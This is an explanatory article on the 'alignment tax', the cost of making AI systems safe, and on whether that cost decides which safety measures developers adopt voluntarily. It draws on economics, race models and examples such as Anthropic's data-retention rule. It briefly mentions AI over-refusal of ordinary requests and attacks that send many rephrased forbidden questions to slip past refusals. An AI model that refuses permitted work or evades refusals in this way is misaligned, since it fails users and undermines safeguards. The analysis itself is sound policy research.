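# The alignment tax and the voluntary adoption of AI safety measures

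## The alignment tax and the claim that it decides adoption

An alignment tax is the extra burden of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe or aligned, compared with building the same system without that effort. It can be money, staff time, computing, delay or a less able system, and some papers call it a "safety tax". Researchers call a system aligned when it is trying to do what its operators want. The tax matters because AI developers take many of their precautions by choice. If a precaution is burdensome and a company's rivals skip it, the company has a reason to skip it too.

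The alignment tax is like the burden of using a bicycle lock. A cyclist with a lock has to buy it, carry it and spend half a minute fastening it at each stop. The tax is the extra money, effort and time compared with riding without a lock, and it applies whether or not anyone tries to steal the bicycle. Similarly, a company that wants its chatbot to refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent has staff write and grade example conversations, pays for the computing to train the model on them, and spends weeks testing whether a determined user can get round the refusals. The finished chatbot may also turn away a chemistry student with an ordinary homework question, a fault that researchers call over-refusal. All of this counts towards the tax, and the baseline is the chatbot the company could have released without this work.

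markovial and Dakara warn in their wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, that the word "tax" can mislead, because the alignment tax includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. The word can also mislead because no authority levies this tax, and a developer can avoid it by not doing the alignment work.

### Where the term comes from

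The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. In February 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, compared two imaginary projects to build an advanced AI with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would ordinarily take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three; if it took ten, the careful one would take at least twelve.

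He argued partly by analogy. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and engineers check a space probe with unusual care because nobody can repair it after launch. He also listed work that an AI project in particular would take on: extra components for monitoring, people who must approve major steps and so slow everything down, and a refusal to use large opaque networks in the parts of the system that people most need to understand. None of this is measurement. The 50% is a judgement about a kind of system that nobody had built. Yudkowsky himself thought it low, to go by a dialogue he published that November, in which a character gives the same figure and calls it a very optimistic lower bound. (The passage appears in *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a later post on how to plan against threats to humanity's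 survival.)

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, popularized the idea. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from a talk he gave in 2019 at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He credited Yudkowsky with the idea but described the tax differently, as how much less competent an AI has to be if it is robustly trying to do what Christiano wants than if it is not. He posted the slides that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). A transcript followed in April 2020, along with a summary by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* wiki page cites both for Christiano's view.

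By 2022 the term was appearing in AI companies' own technical papers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they wanted a procedure that "avoids an alignment tax", because such a tax gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

The meaning of "alignment tax" changed. Yudkowsky was estimating the delay in building a future superintelligence, while Ouyang and colleagues were concerned with how well an existing language model performs on existing tasks. Either tax can be small while the other is large. A company might find that aligning this year's chatbot makes it a better product, and still have no practical way to align a system far more capable than its own staff. What developers have done so far is evidence about the tax on their current products, and only indirect evidence about the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

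Shah noted in a comment on Christiano's slides that their diagram applied the tax only to alignment, not to the separate tasks of making AI competent or coping with its effects on society. People now also apply the term to precautions such as content filters, outside audits and postponed releases. Anyone asking which precautions developers adopt needs this broader meaning, because these are the precautions available.

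### Paying the tax or reducing it

One of the two responses Christiano distinguished is to pay the alignment tax. According to markovial and Dakara, this requires companies, governments and others to be willing to accept the extra cost and not deploy a system until it is aligned. The EA Forum entry adds that someone could persuade individual developers to pay, or arrange coordination so that a group of them can pay together. Shah placed one branch of strategy and policy work here, as work that improves the ability to pay.

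The other response is to reduce the tax, which researchers can do in two ways. They can advance kinds of AI that are easier to align from the start. Christiano's example was a system whose beliefs about the world people can interpret, as opposed to a black box that its builders optimise without understanding. If the interpretable system could be made to work as well as the black box, developers would give up little by choosing it. Alternatively, researchers can find ways to align the algorithms developers already use. The aim, as markovial and Dakara put it, is a tax "low enough that the developers would be willing to pay it".

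Reducing the tax still leaves some of it for someone to pay. A developer adopts a safety measure when its cost to them, *c*, is no more than *w*, the most they are willing to bear for it. Research that makes safety cheaper lowers *c*. Persuasion, public pressure, fear of lawsuits and customer demand all raise *w*.

Markovial and Dakara also describe two extremes. With "no tax", the system loses no performance when it is aligned, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "max tax", it loses all of its performance, so people must either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI. They expect the actual tax to be somewhere in between.

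The "no tax" case is defined by performance alone, although the tax itself is defined to include time and computing. A measure that left a model's abilities unchanged but added six months of testing would therefore have no tax under the first definition and a large one under the second. A company also needs a reason to adopt a measure, even when it has no reason against it. A busy company may leave a precaution with no tax undone for years because nobody inside or outside the company is asking for it, so *w* can be zero as well.

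### The claim as four premises

The view under examination is that the size of the tax decides which safety measures developers adopt when nobody makes them. Set out in steps, it comes to this:

1. Safety measures differ widely in what they cost a developer.
2. Competition punishes a developer who bears a cost that its rivals avoid.
3. Cheap or profitable measures therefore spread without a legal requirement, and costly ones do not.
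4. Cost itself explains this pattern, and not something else that happens to go along with cost.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main safety measures, trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. People rate or rank samples of the model's output. The developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores well. The developer pays for raters and computing, and runs some risk that the model gets worse at other things.

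A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens what users send and what the main model writes, and blocks dangerous content. It uses computing power for every message a user sends, and it sometimes blocks harmless ones.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read the chain of thought for signs of trouble, which makes it a safety tool. But the ability to reason is also much of what customers pay for, so any safety training that weakens it makes the model less valuable to them.

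A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at which level of capability. Publishing one takes almost no effort, but following it may delay a release if the policy obliges the company to hold back a finished model until the safeguards are ready. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, later distinguished this kind of delay from lost performance and the expense of development.

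The claim concerns voluntary adoption, meaning the use of a measure that no law or regulator requires at that time. The opposite is a mandate, a legal requirement with penalties. A pledge that a company signs with a government is still voluntary if the company faces no penalty for breaking it. By this definition, a company that adopts a measure a year before a law takes effect has also adopted it voluntarily, though it may only be preparing for the law. Its behavior is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if it had expected no law.

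A high alignment tax discourages adoption largely because developers compete. Christiano reasoned that people who deploy AI face a trade-off between the most effective system and the one that is robustly beneficial, and that competition pushes them a long way towards the first. He guessed that there would still be a problem without competition, maybe a third as large, because most people want to be richer next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. If he is right, even a developer with no rivals would decline to adopt some safety measures with a high alignment tax.

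Developers decide whether to adopt a precaution before they know what it will cost, and often before they know whether they need it. They therefore act on the cost they expect, and they can picture a faster rival beating them more easily than an accident that may never happen. Even a measure with a low actual cost could fail to spread because developers overestimated it.

The fourth premise matters most in practice and is also the hardest to establish. Even if low-cost measures are everywhere and costly ones are rare, the low-cost ones may also be the ones customers want. RLHF is the obvious example, since customers will pay for a model whose answers people rate highly. Here *c* is low and *w* is high, so a list of adopted measures cannot show which of them led to adoption. Separating the two requires low-cost measures that no customer asked for, or costly ones that customers, staff or the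 public demanded. If developers don't adopt the first kind, then lowering costs is not enough to get safety adopted. High cost does not prevent adoption if they take up the second kind without a mandate.

### Who relies on the claim

The claim appeals most directly to people who would rather fund research than write rules. If developers adopt safety measures when the alignment tax is low, research that lowers the tax should lead to more adoption. Similarly, *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that researchers were wrong to assume a significant tax, and should adjust their strategies to the possibility that some safety work makes systems more useful. The post draws on a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance AI's capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment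 and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. These answers are evidence of what alignment researchers find acceptable, not of what companies will adopt.

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025) made a more political version of the argument in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and the $500 billion Stargate computing project was announced in the United States. It reported that policymakers in Washington were by then taking advanced AI seriously, but that many were wary of emphasizing safety at the expense of progress and were looking for approaches that could win political support. Research that lowers the alignment tax is easier to offer these policymakers than a rule that imposes it.

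Others accept the same four premises and draw the opposite conclusion, that rules are needed. If costly measures do not spread by themselves, and safety depends on some of them, then somebody has to require those. If a rule binds every competitor, no company falls behind a rival by complying. This is Christiano's "pay the tax" response, with a government doing the coordinating.

Some people also use the claim to argue against safety measures of any kind. They say guardrails mean losing to whichever competitor moves fastest. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, by AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, reports that some policymakers and investors immediately associate "safety" with compliance costs, slowdowns and lost market share. AE Studio disputes this view, citing the F-16 fighter, whose advocates military leaders at first dismissed as naïve for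 insisting on a light aircraft. But the F-16 shows only that a constraint can turn out to be an advantage, and whether this is true of AI safety constraints has to be determined separately for each measure.

People who favor research and people who favor rules therefore disagree mostly about how many of the important measures research can give a low *c*, and how soon. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that markets and technical work take time to adapt, while AI systems improve faster than human institutions respond. It therefore doubts that safety will take care of itself, though it sees some truth in the argument that people will spend more on safety as they put AI to more critical uses. A measure whose *c* became low five years after it was needed would satisfy all four premises but protect nobody during those five years.

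## Kinds of cost and how each is measured

The cost *c* that a developer weighs is several costs in different units, such as points on a test, dollars, weeks and lost customers. Jan Leike separated some of them in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the end of 2022. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the staff time, computing and pay for human raters that go into aligning it. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. (A pretrained model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, but has had no training yet in how to behave.)

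A single precaution can involve all three taxes. Suppose a company trains its chatbot not to help with nerve agents. If the chatbot then refuses a chemistry student's homework question, that refusal is part of the performance tax. The work of the staff who write example conversations for the training is part of the development tax, and the weeks of testing are part of the time-to-deployment tax.

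### Lost ability

Developers usually measure a performance tax by running the same benchmark, a standard set of test questions, before and after alignment training. Leike defines the tax separately for each capability. A capability has a performance tax if the pretrained model scores *Z* on it and the aligned model scores a lower *Z′*.

The same training can therefore weaken one ability and leave another almost unchanged. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), researchers trained a language model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its score for extracting information from text stayed within five points of its earlier level. It became slightly worse at writing JSON, a structured data format, and far worse at a third task, which the researchers call "router". An average over the three tasks would have hidden these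 differences. A less careful way of scoring the answers would have shown a collapse in ability that had not happened. The researchers tested a single model on artificial preferences, so the pattern may not hold for commercial systems.

Some researchers define the tax so that it can't be negative. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, the tax is the drop in the reasoning score compared with the same model before safety training, and zero if the score does not drop:

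tax = max(0, score before − score after)

This formula gives a tax of zero whenever safety training improves reasoning. Leike's definition allows a negative tax, and he notes that alignment training has sometimes raised scores on several benchmarks.

Benchmarks also miss some of what customers care about. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, to follow instructions. It lost points on some benchmarks, but most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to models of similar size without that training. Conversely, a benchmark of the underlying model can miss a loss in the product's performance. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Leike counts this as a performance tax because the product did some jobs worse than it could have, regardless of what the underlying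 model could draw.

### Money and time

Leike guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT was about 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, an estimate he called "pretty rough". It covers the software for RLHF, hiring and managing raters, computing, and the researchers' own effort. Most of this work does not depend on the size of the model, so aligning one ten times larger would have taken about as much effort. The percentage should therefore fall as models become more expensive, unless developers do more alignment work on them. Leike expected they would, since an expensive model justifies a bigger alignment team.

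Companies seldom publish enough to check an estimate like this. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, said in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. It did not disclose its spending on safety research in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The 6% is not comparable with Leike's 5–20%, because Leike compared the whole cost of aligning one model, including people's time, with the cost of developing that model. Anthropic's figure is the share of its research computing that went to safety work of every kind in a single week. Some of that work may also have made Claude a better product, and to that extent it is not a tax.

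To explain the time-to-deployment tax, Leike described OpenAI's work after pretraining. Staff collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, applied RLHF and had people evaluate the result. Most of these steps had to wait for the one before, and each usually needed debugging. The work took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse much of the data and code and produce a "pretty good model" within three months.

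Some of those nine months probably don't count toward the alignment tax, which includes only the time that alignment adds. A developer who skipped alignment would still need time to prepare a model for sale. Similarly, if safety testing and other preparations run in parallel and both take six weeks, the testing adds no delay.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), published nearly three years before Leike's post, makes a similar division. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if it can be ready as soon as they are, or not much later. Leike compares an aligned model with an unaligned version of itself, whereas Kokotajlo compares it with rival systems. By Kokotajlo's measure, a company with a long lead can stay competitive despite a large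 alignment tax, while one that is far behind can be uncompetitive even with no tax.

Kokotajlo used his division to show that a cost can decide the outcome in one situation and hardly matter in another. In one of his scenarios, AI systems above a certain level of ability improve themselves so fast that the first project to reach that level gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price but takes 100 days longer to build would lose. In another scenario, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades. A 100-day delay matters little there, and price and performance decide which systems spread. Kokotajlo thought that training AI systems to have human values might take a long time to get right but would have little effect on their price or performance, so it would suit the gradual scenario much better than the sudden one.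 He called these judgements "mere hot takes" and did not claim that either scenario was likely.

### Lost ability as extra computing

It is hard to say whether a developer loses more from a two-point drop in a model's mathematics score or from a month's delay in its release. Leike proposed converting lost performance into computing, which has a price. A developer can often raise a model's score by using more computing each time it answers a question. If the aligned model scores *Z′* and needs *T*% more computing to match the unaligned model's score of *Z*, Leike calls this a *T*% alignment tax.

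One simple way to use more computing is best-of-*N*. The model writes *N* answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Suppose an aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task to match its unaligned version. It writes two answers where the unaligned model writes one, which is twice the work, so the tax is 100%.

In Leike's next example, the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and he gives the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. Counted the same way as the first example, it is 30%. For 100 tasks with answers of equal length, the unaligned model writes 100 answers. The aligned model writes one answer for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other ten, a total of 130, which is 30% more. Multiplying four by 10% counts all four answers to a hard task as extra, including the one the unaligned model would also have written. By that method, best-of-2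 on every task would be a 200% tax.

In general, if a developer uses best-of-*N* on a share *p* of tasks, then

*T* = *p* × (*N* − 1)

where the first example has *p* = 1 and *N* = 2, and the second has *p* = 0.1 and *N* = 4. This leaves out the computing that the second model needs to score the answers, which is usually much less than the computing needed to write them. The formula also shows why an expensive safeguard can be affordable if a developer uses it on very few tasks, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes for the most dangerous ones. The correction from 40% to 30% does not affect Leike's wider argument, since he thought even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market.

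A more serious difficulty is that extra computing cannot always recover the lost score. The second model makes mistakes, and the more answers it scores, the more likely it is to give a bad one the top score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* reports that quality gets worse as *N* grows for this reason, and offers a different selection method to avoid it. An aligned model may also keep giving the same answer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a study of how to detect when a model is unsure, reports that when an aligned model was sampled ten times per question, all ten answers were equivalent on 40% of the questions. A looser way of grouping answers raised this to 79%. Picking the best of ten equivalent answers doesn't improve the score, so on such questions best-of-*N* gives no value of *T*, however much computing the developer uses.

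Where extra computing does help, each further point tends to require more of it than the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses the results OpenAI published for o1, an early reasoning model, on a mathematics competition, where each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing. If, as an invented example, a model gains three points each time its developer doubles the computing, then recovering three lost points takes twice the computing, a 100% tax. Recovering six points means a 300% tax, and recovering nine means 700%. Two safety techniques with similar benchmark losses can therefore require very different amounts of extra computing to offset them.

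*T* also depends on how efficiently the developer uses computing. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on only about a fifth of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model writes. It matched best-of-8 with about twice the computing of an ordinary answer. In Leike's terms, the tax is 700% for best-of-8 and about 100% for the newer method. The method was meant to make answers better aligned rather than to recover lost ability, but a developer would pay for the computing either way. A published figure for *T* is out of date as soon as someone finds a way to reach the same score with less computing.

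### Costs outside the three categories

A safety measure has a customer cost when the developer loses money because customers dislike the measure, even if the model is just as capable, costs no more to develop and is released no later. A recent case at Anthropic shows how this can happen.

Many businesses use AI models under "zero data retention" contracts, which forbid the developer to keep their prompts or the models' answers. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and answers for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gave a safety reason: some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. The rule did not reduce the models' abilities, and the storage can't have cost much. But *Anthropic Drops Data Retention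 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported complaints from businesses that the rule made the models difficult to use with sensitive information.

In a report that August, Anthropic conceded that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not follow (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). In November it began to let business customers keep the 30-day copy on their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the copy from time to time and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it detects a possible attack, but Anthropic can no longer read the conversations. The new arrangement probably drives away far fewer customers, but it may also protect less, because a customer planning an attack would get the alert too.

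Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much business it lost because of the original retention rule. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons, along with some unpopular Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and a possible summer lull. This is his inference, and the revenue figure alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

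Outside audits have a different kind of cost, the risk of a leak. An auditor may need to know how a company trained a model, what its tests revealed and how its safeguards work, and anyone who knows these things could pass them to a rival or an attacker. The company loses nothing unless there is a leak, so it has to estimate the cost as the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do.

The cost of lawsuits is harder to measure because safety work can make them more or less likely to succeed. Testing creates a written record that the company knew about a danger, which a person harmed by the model could use in court. But testing should also make harm rarer. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and a company that tests nothing faces that risk in full.

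A delay also costs revenue, which the number of days does not measure. Leike pointed out that each day of delay has a commercial cost if customers would have paid for the unaligned model. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, according to Wang and Soni. To price even a two-week delay, a company has to guess how much more it would have earned each day with the new model than with the old one, and whether its customers will wait. It loses two weeks of that extra revenue if they wait, but may lose a year of revenue from them if they sign a year's contract with a rival.

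### The choice of baseline

Each of these costs is a difference between two systems, so its size depends on the system chosen for comparison. The EA Forum defines the alignment tax relative to "unaligned AI", which could mean several different systems. Researchers generally compare a model with its version before safety training, because they can give both the same test. A customer is more likely to compare it with a rival developer's model.

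The choice of baseline can change the sign of the tax. OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model, but pretrained models are awkward to use because, as Leike put it, "they aren't trying to help you". Against that baseline, almost any training in following instructions appears to carry no tax. A stricter baseline would be an OpenAI model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse anything. Comparing against it would measure the tax from refusals. Leike acknowledged that the customers' preference does not measure this.

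The less safe system may also have costs. Anthropic warned in its filing that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Suppose a test costs $5 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million withdrawal from 10% to 4%. The test saves $6 million on average, so its expected net cost is minus $1 million, though that year's accounts will probably show only the $5 million.

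The size of an alignment tax also depends on how much risk a developer accepts. A cyclist who accepts a higher chance of theft can spend less by buying a thin cable instead of a heavy steel lock. Similarly, Leike's time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a model "sufficiently aligned", so a company can shorten it just by deciding that less alignment is sufficient.

### Safety tax functions

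Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) models a dangerous technology whose builders spend money on making it more capable and on making it safe. At each level of capability, they must have spent a certain amount on safety to avoid the danger. The required safety tax is that amount divided by what they have spent on capability, and a safety tax function shows how this ratio changes as the technology becomes more powerful. The function describes how much spending is needed, which may be far more than anyone spends, while Anthropic's 6% is a figure for actual spending.

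The shape of the function depends on the problem. Some problems are "once-and-done". After engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings. Others are "ongoing", like computer security, where each new system gives attackers new openings. Many are a mixture, with one large problem to solve and a smaller cost that remains forever. Cotton-Barratt thought that the required tax would typically rise to a peak and then fall. A technology needs little safety work while it is weak. As it grows more powerful, its builders have to pay for research into making it safe as well as for the safety measures themselves. Once that research is done, only the routine measures remain.

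The table shows three such technologies. The figures are invented, and all spending is cumulative.

| Spent on capability | Safety spending needed: one-off problem | Permanent cost | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million (20%) | $5 million (5%) | $1 million (1%) |
| $1 billion | $20 million (2%) | $50 million (5%) | $500 million (50%) |
| $10 billion | $20 million (0.2%) | $500 million (5%) | $800 million (8%) |

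The technology in the last column looks the cheapest to make safe at $100 million, but at $1 billion its required tax is ten times that of the next most expensive. Developers who looked only at their costs so far could not tell which column they were in.

Cotton-Barratt guessed that the tax's peak height matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay it. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, but people would need very serious coordination to pay a thousand times what they spend on capability. After the height, he listed how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts, and how high the tax remains afterwards. He also replaced the single curve with a set of contours, one for each level of risk that people might accept. For a well-understood engineering problem, the contours lie close together, so a little more spending buys a lot more safety. For AI they may be far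 apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

AI's required tax may rise. Leike said his calculation, in which nine months became three, had a flaw: more capable models will at some point need different techniques. RLHF relies on people judging which answer is better, which they can't do reliably when the work is too hard for them to check. Anthropic's retention rule applied only to its most capable models, so a company that had measured its customer costs a year earlier would have missed it. Anthropic also told investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Cotton-Barratt expected the required tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat more capable than people. Like Yudkowsky's 50%, this is a judgement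 about systems that nobody has built.

The tax could also fall if researchers found a way of aligning AI that kept working as systems became more capable. Leike treated finding one as a one-time development cost. He thought AI systems might do much of the research, in which case it would matter little if they were very inefficient at it. If the computing for alignment research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. But if people have to repeat the research for every generation, and each generation has a higher performance tax than the last, the taxes compound.

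## How competition turns a cost into a reason not to adopt

The claim's second premise is that competition puts a developer at a disadvantage if it bears a cost its rivals avoid. A simple game shows when this is true.

Two equally strong developers sell similar chatbots, and each can adopt the same safety measure. Adopting it costs a developer *c* but saves it *a* on average, because fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits, refunds and emergency repairs. If only one developer adopts, some of its customers find its chatbot slower or more restrictive and switch to the other, taking sales worth *g*. If both adopt, or neither does, the chatbots remain alike and nobody switches. All amounts are profits in millions of dollars.

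If the rival has not adopted, a developer who adopts saves *a*, pays *c* and loses *g*. If the rival has adopted, a developer who also adopts saves *a*, pays *c* and gives up the *g* it could have taken from the rival by not adopting. Either way its profit changes by *a* − *c* − *g*. Adopting is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, exactly when

*a* − *c* > *g*

The table shows three measures that each save the adopter 3.

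| | *c* = 1, *g* = 1 | *c* = 1, *g* = 4 | *c* = 5, *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 2 each | 2 each | −2 each |
| Only one adopts | adopter 1, rival 1 | adopter −2, rival 4 | adopter −3, rival 1 |
| Neither adopts | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| What they do | both adopt | neither adopts | neither adopts |

When *c* and *g* are both 1, the developers adopt without any agreement. When *g* is 4, they don't, although each would earn 2 if both adopted and nothing if neither did. Each developer does better by refusing, whatever its rival does. It earns 4 instead of 2 if the rival adopts, and avoids a loss of 2 if the rival refuses. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 5, the measure costs more than it saves, so even a developer with no rival would reject it.

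The measure costs 1 in two of these examples, but the developers adopt it in only one. They would also adopt a measure that cost 5 if it saved them 8 and moved sales worth only 1. In this game, the highest cost a developer will accept for a measure, called *w* earlier, is *a* − *g*, so competition lowers *w* by the value of the sales at risk. An outsider can't tell from non-adoption alone whether the developers feared losing customers or the measure would have saved them less than it cost.

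The sales at risk can be small when the cost is large, and vice versa. A company that spends $10 million on extra testing loses no sales if its customers never notice the testing and it doesn't delay a release. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which many businesses disliked, probably had a low *c* and a high *g*.

### What a legal requirement changes

A mandate adds a penalty for not adopting. If the expected penalty is *F*, a developer does better by adopting when *a* − *c* + *F* > *g*.

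For the measure with *c* = 1 and *g* = 1, a mandate adds little except paperwork, because both developers would adopt anyway. With *g* = 4, *F* has to be more than 2, so if inspectors catch only half of the developers who refuse, the fine itself has to be more than 4. Both developers then adopt, neither pays the fine, and each earns 2 instead of nothing, which gives them a reason to ask for a law that restricts them. Each would earn 4 under a law that restricted only its rival, so a developer may support a mandate and still lobby for an exemption. If the law reaches only one developer because the other is in a different country, the one it reaches loses 2.

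If the two developers only promise each other to adopt, the figures in the table don't change, so each still gains 2 by breaking the promise.

With *c* = 5 and *g* = 1, *F* has to be more than 3, and the law leaves each developer 2 worse off than before. A government may still want the law, because the table leaves out everyone except the developers. Suppose each developer who adopts the measure also prevents $10 million of harm to other people, such as patients at a hospital whose computers a criminal would have attacked with the chatbot's help. Each adoption then costs $5 million and prevents $13 million of losses. A government would also have to weigh the inconvenience to customers, but the sales *g* largely cancel out, since one developer's loss is the other's gain.

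The developer's condition, *a* − *c* > *g*, does not include the 10. A developer who cared only about profit would make the same choice if the 10 were 1,000. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who decide whether to cause it. Competition makes this problem worse but does not create it, because a developer with no rivals would also ignore the 10.

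### Races with one winner

Much later work builds on an early model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

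Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

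*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, *s* is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams were only half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), they would choose complete safety.

The maximum capability μ is closely related to the alignment tax. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on talent rather than on skimping on safety, and the less a team gains by skimping. Two fully hostile teams choose complete safety once μ reaches 2. Armstrong and colleagues suggested directing research towards kinds of AI where taking risks brings little advantage, which is much the same as the advice to reduce the tax.

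They were also surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows every team's capability, the two hostile teams with μ = 1 face a 67% chance of disaster instead of 50%. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. If the leader were any more careful, the second-place team could profitably overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

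These results depend on there being a single race for a single prize. Teams in the model earn nothing along the way, and a disaster leaves a careful loser with the same payoff of 0 as the reckless winner. A developer who expected to sell several more generations of chatbots would have more to lose by being reckless.

### Small leads and cheap computing

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. More performance raises a developer's chance of winning the contest, and more safety lowers the chance that it causes a disaster, which would harm every developer. Performance can also make safety harder to achieve, and a number θ measures how much. If θ = 1, doubling a system's performance halves the safety that the same safety spending buys. Jensen and colleagues describe a high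 θ as a large safety tax. They note that θ could be low or even negative where the market rewards only safe systems, as it might with self-driving cars.

Two further numbers, α and β, describe how fast safety and performance grow with the computing spent on each. If a developer multiplies all of its computing by *k* and divides it as before, the odds against a disaster are multiplied by

*k*^(α − θβ)

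which is an improvement only if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds against a disaster are 9 to 1, a 90% chance of safety. With twice the computing, the odds improve to about 10.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5, but worsen to about 6.4 to 1 if θ is 2. Developers would also change how they divide their computing when its price changed. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this and found the same threshold. When developers are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer only if θ is below α/β, and above it more expensive computing is safer. They established this by calculating the outcome for many sets of values, not by a general proof.

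Their evidence that θ might be low is thin. They cite a 2022 finding that language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as much as models trained to be helpful. Models were much weaker then, and θ might rise as they become more capable.

The effect of competition on safety depends on how close the developers are in capability. According to Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, safety is higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage, because it can be careful and still stay ahead. Safety is lower when rivals are evenly matched, and can be "especially bad" when one has a small lead, because the others may catch up by trading some safety for performance. A large enough subsidy to one developer therefore makes a disaster very unlikely, but a modest one can make it more likely. Even helping the more safety-conscious developer can reduce safety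 overall if its rival responds by being less careful.

In this model, a developer with an overwhelming lead chooses safety partly because the prize is fixed, so it gains nothing by going faster when it is already sure to win. Jensen and colleagues point out that the result would not strictly hold if developers also wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake.

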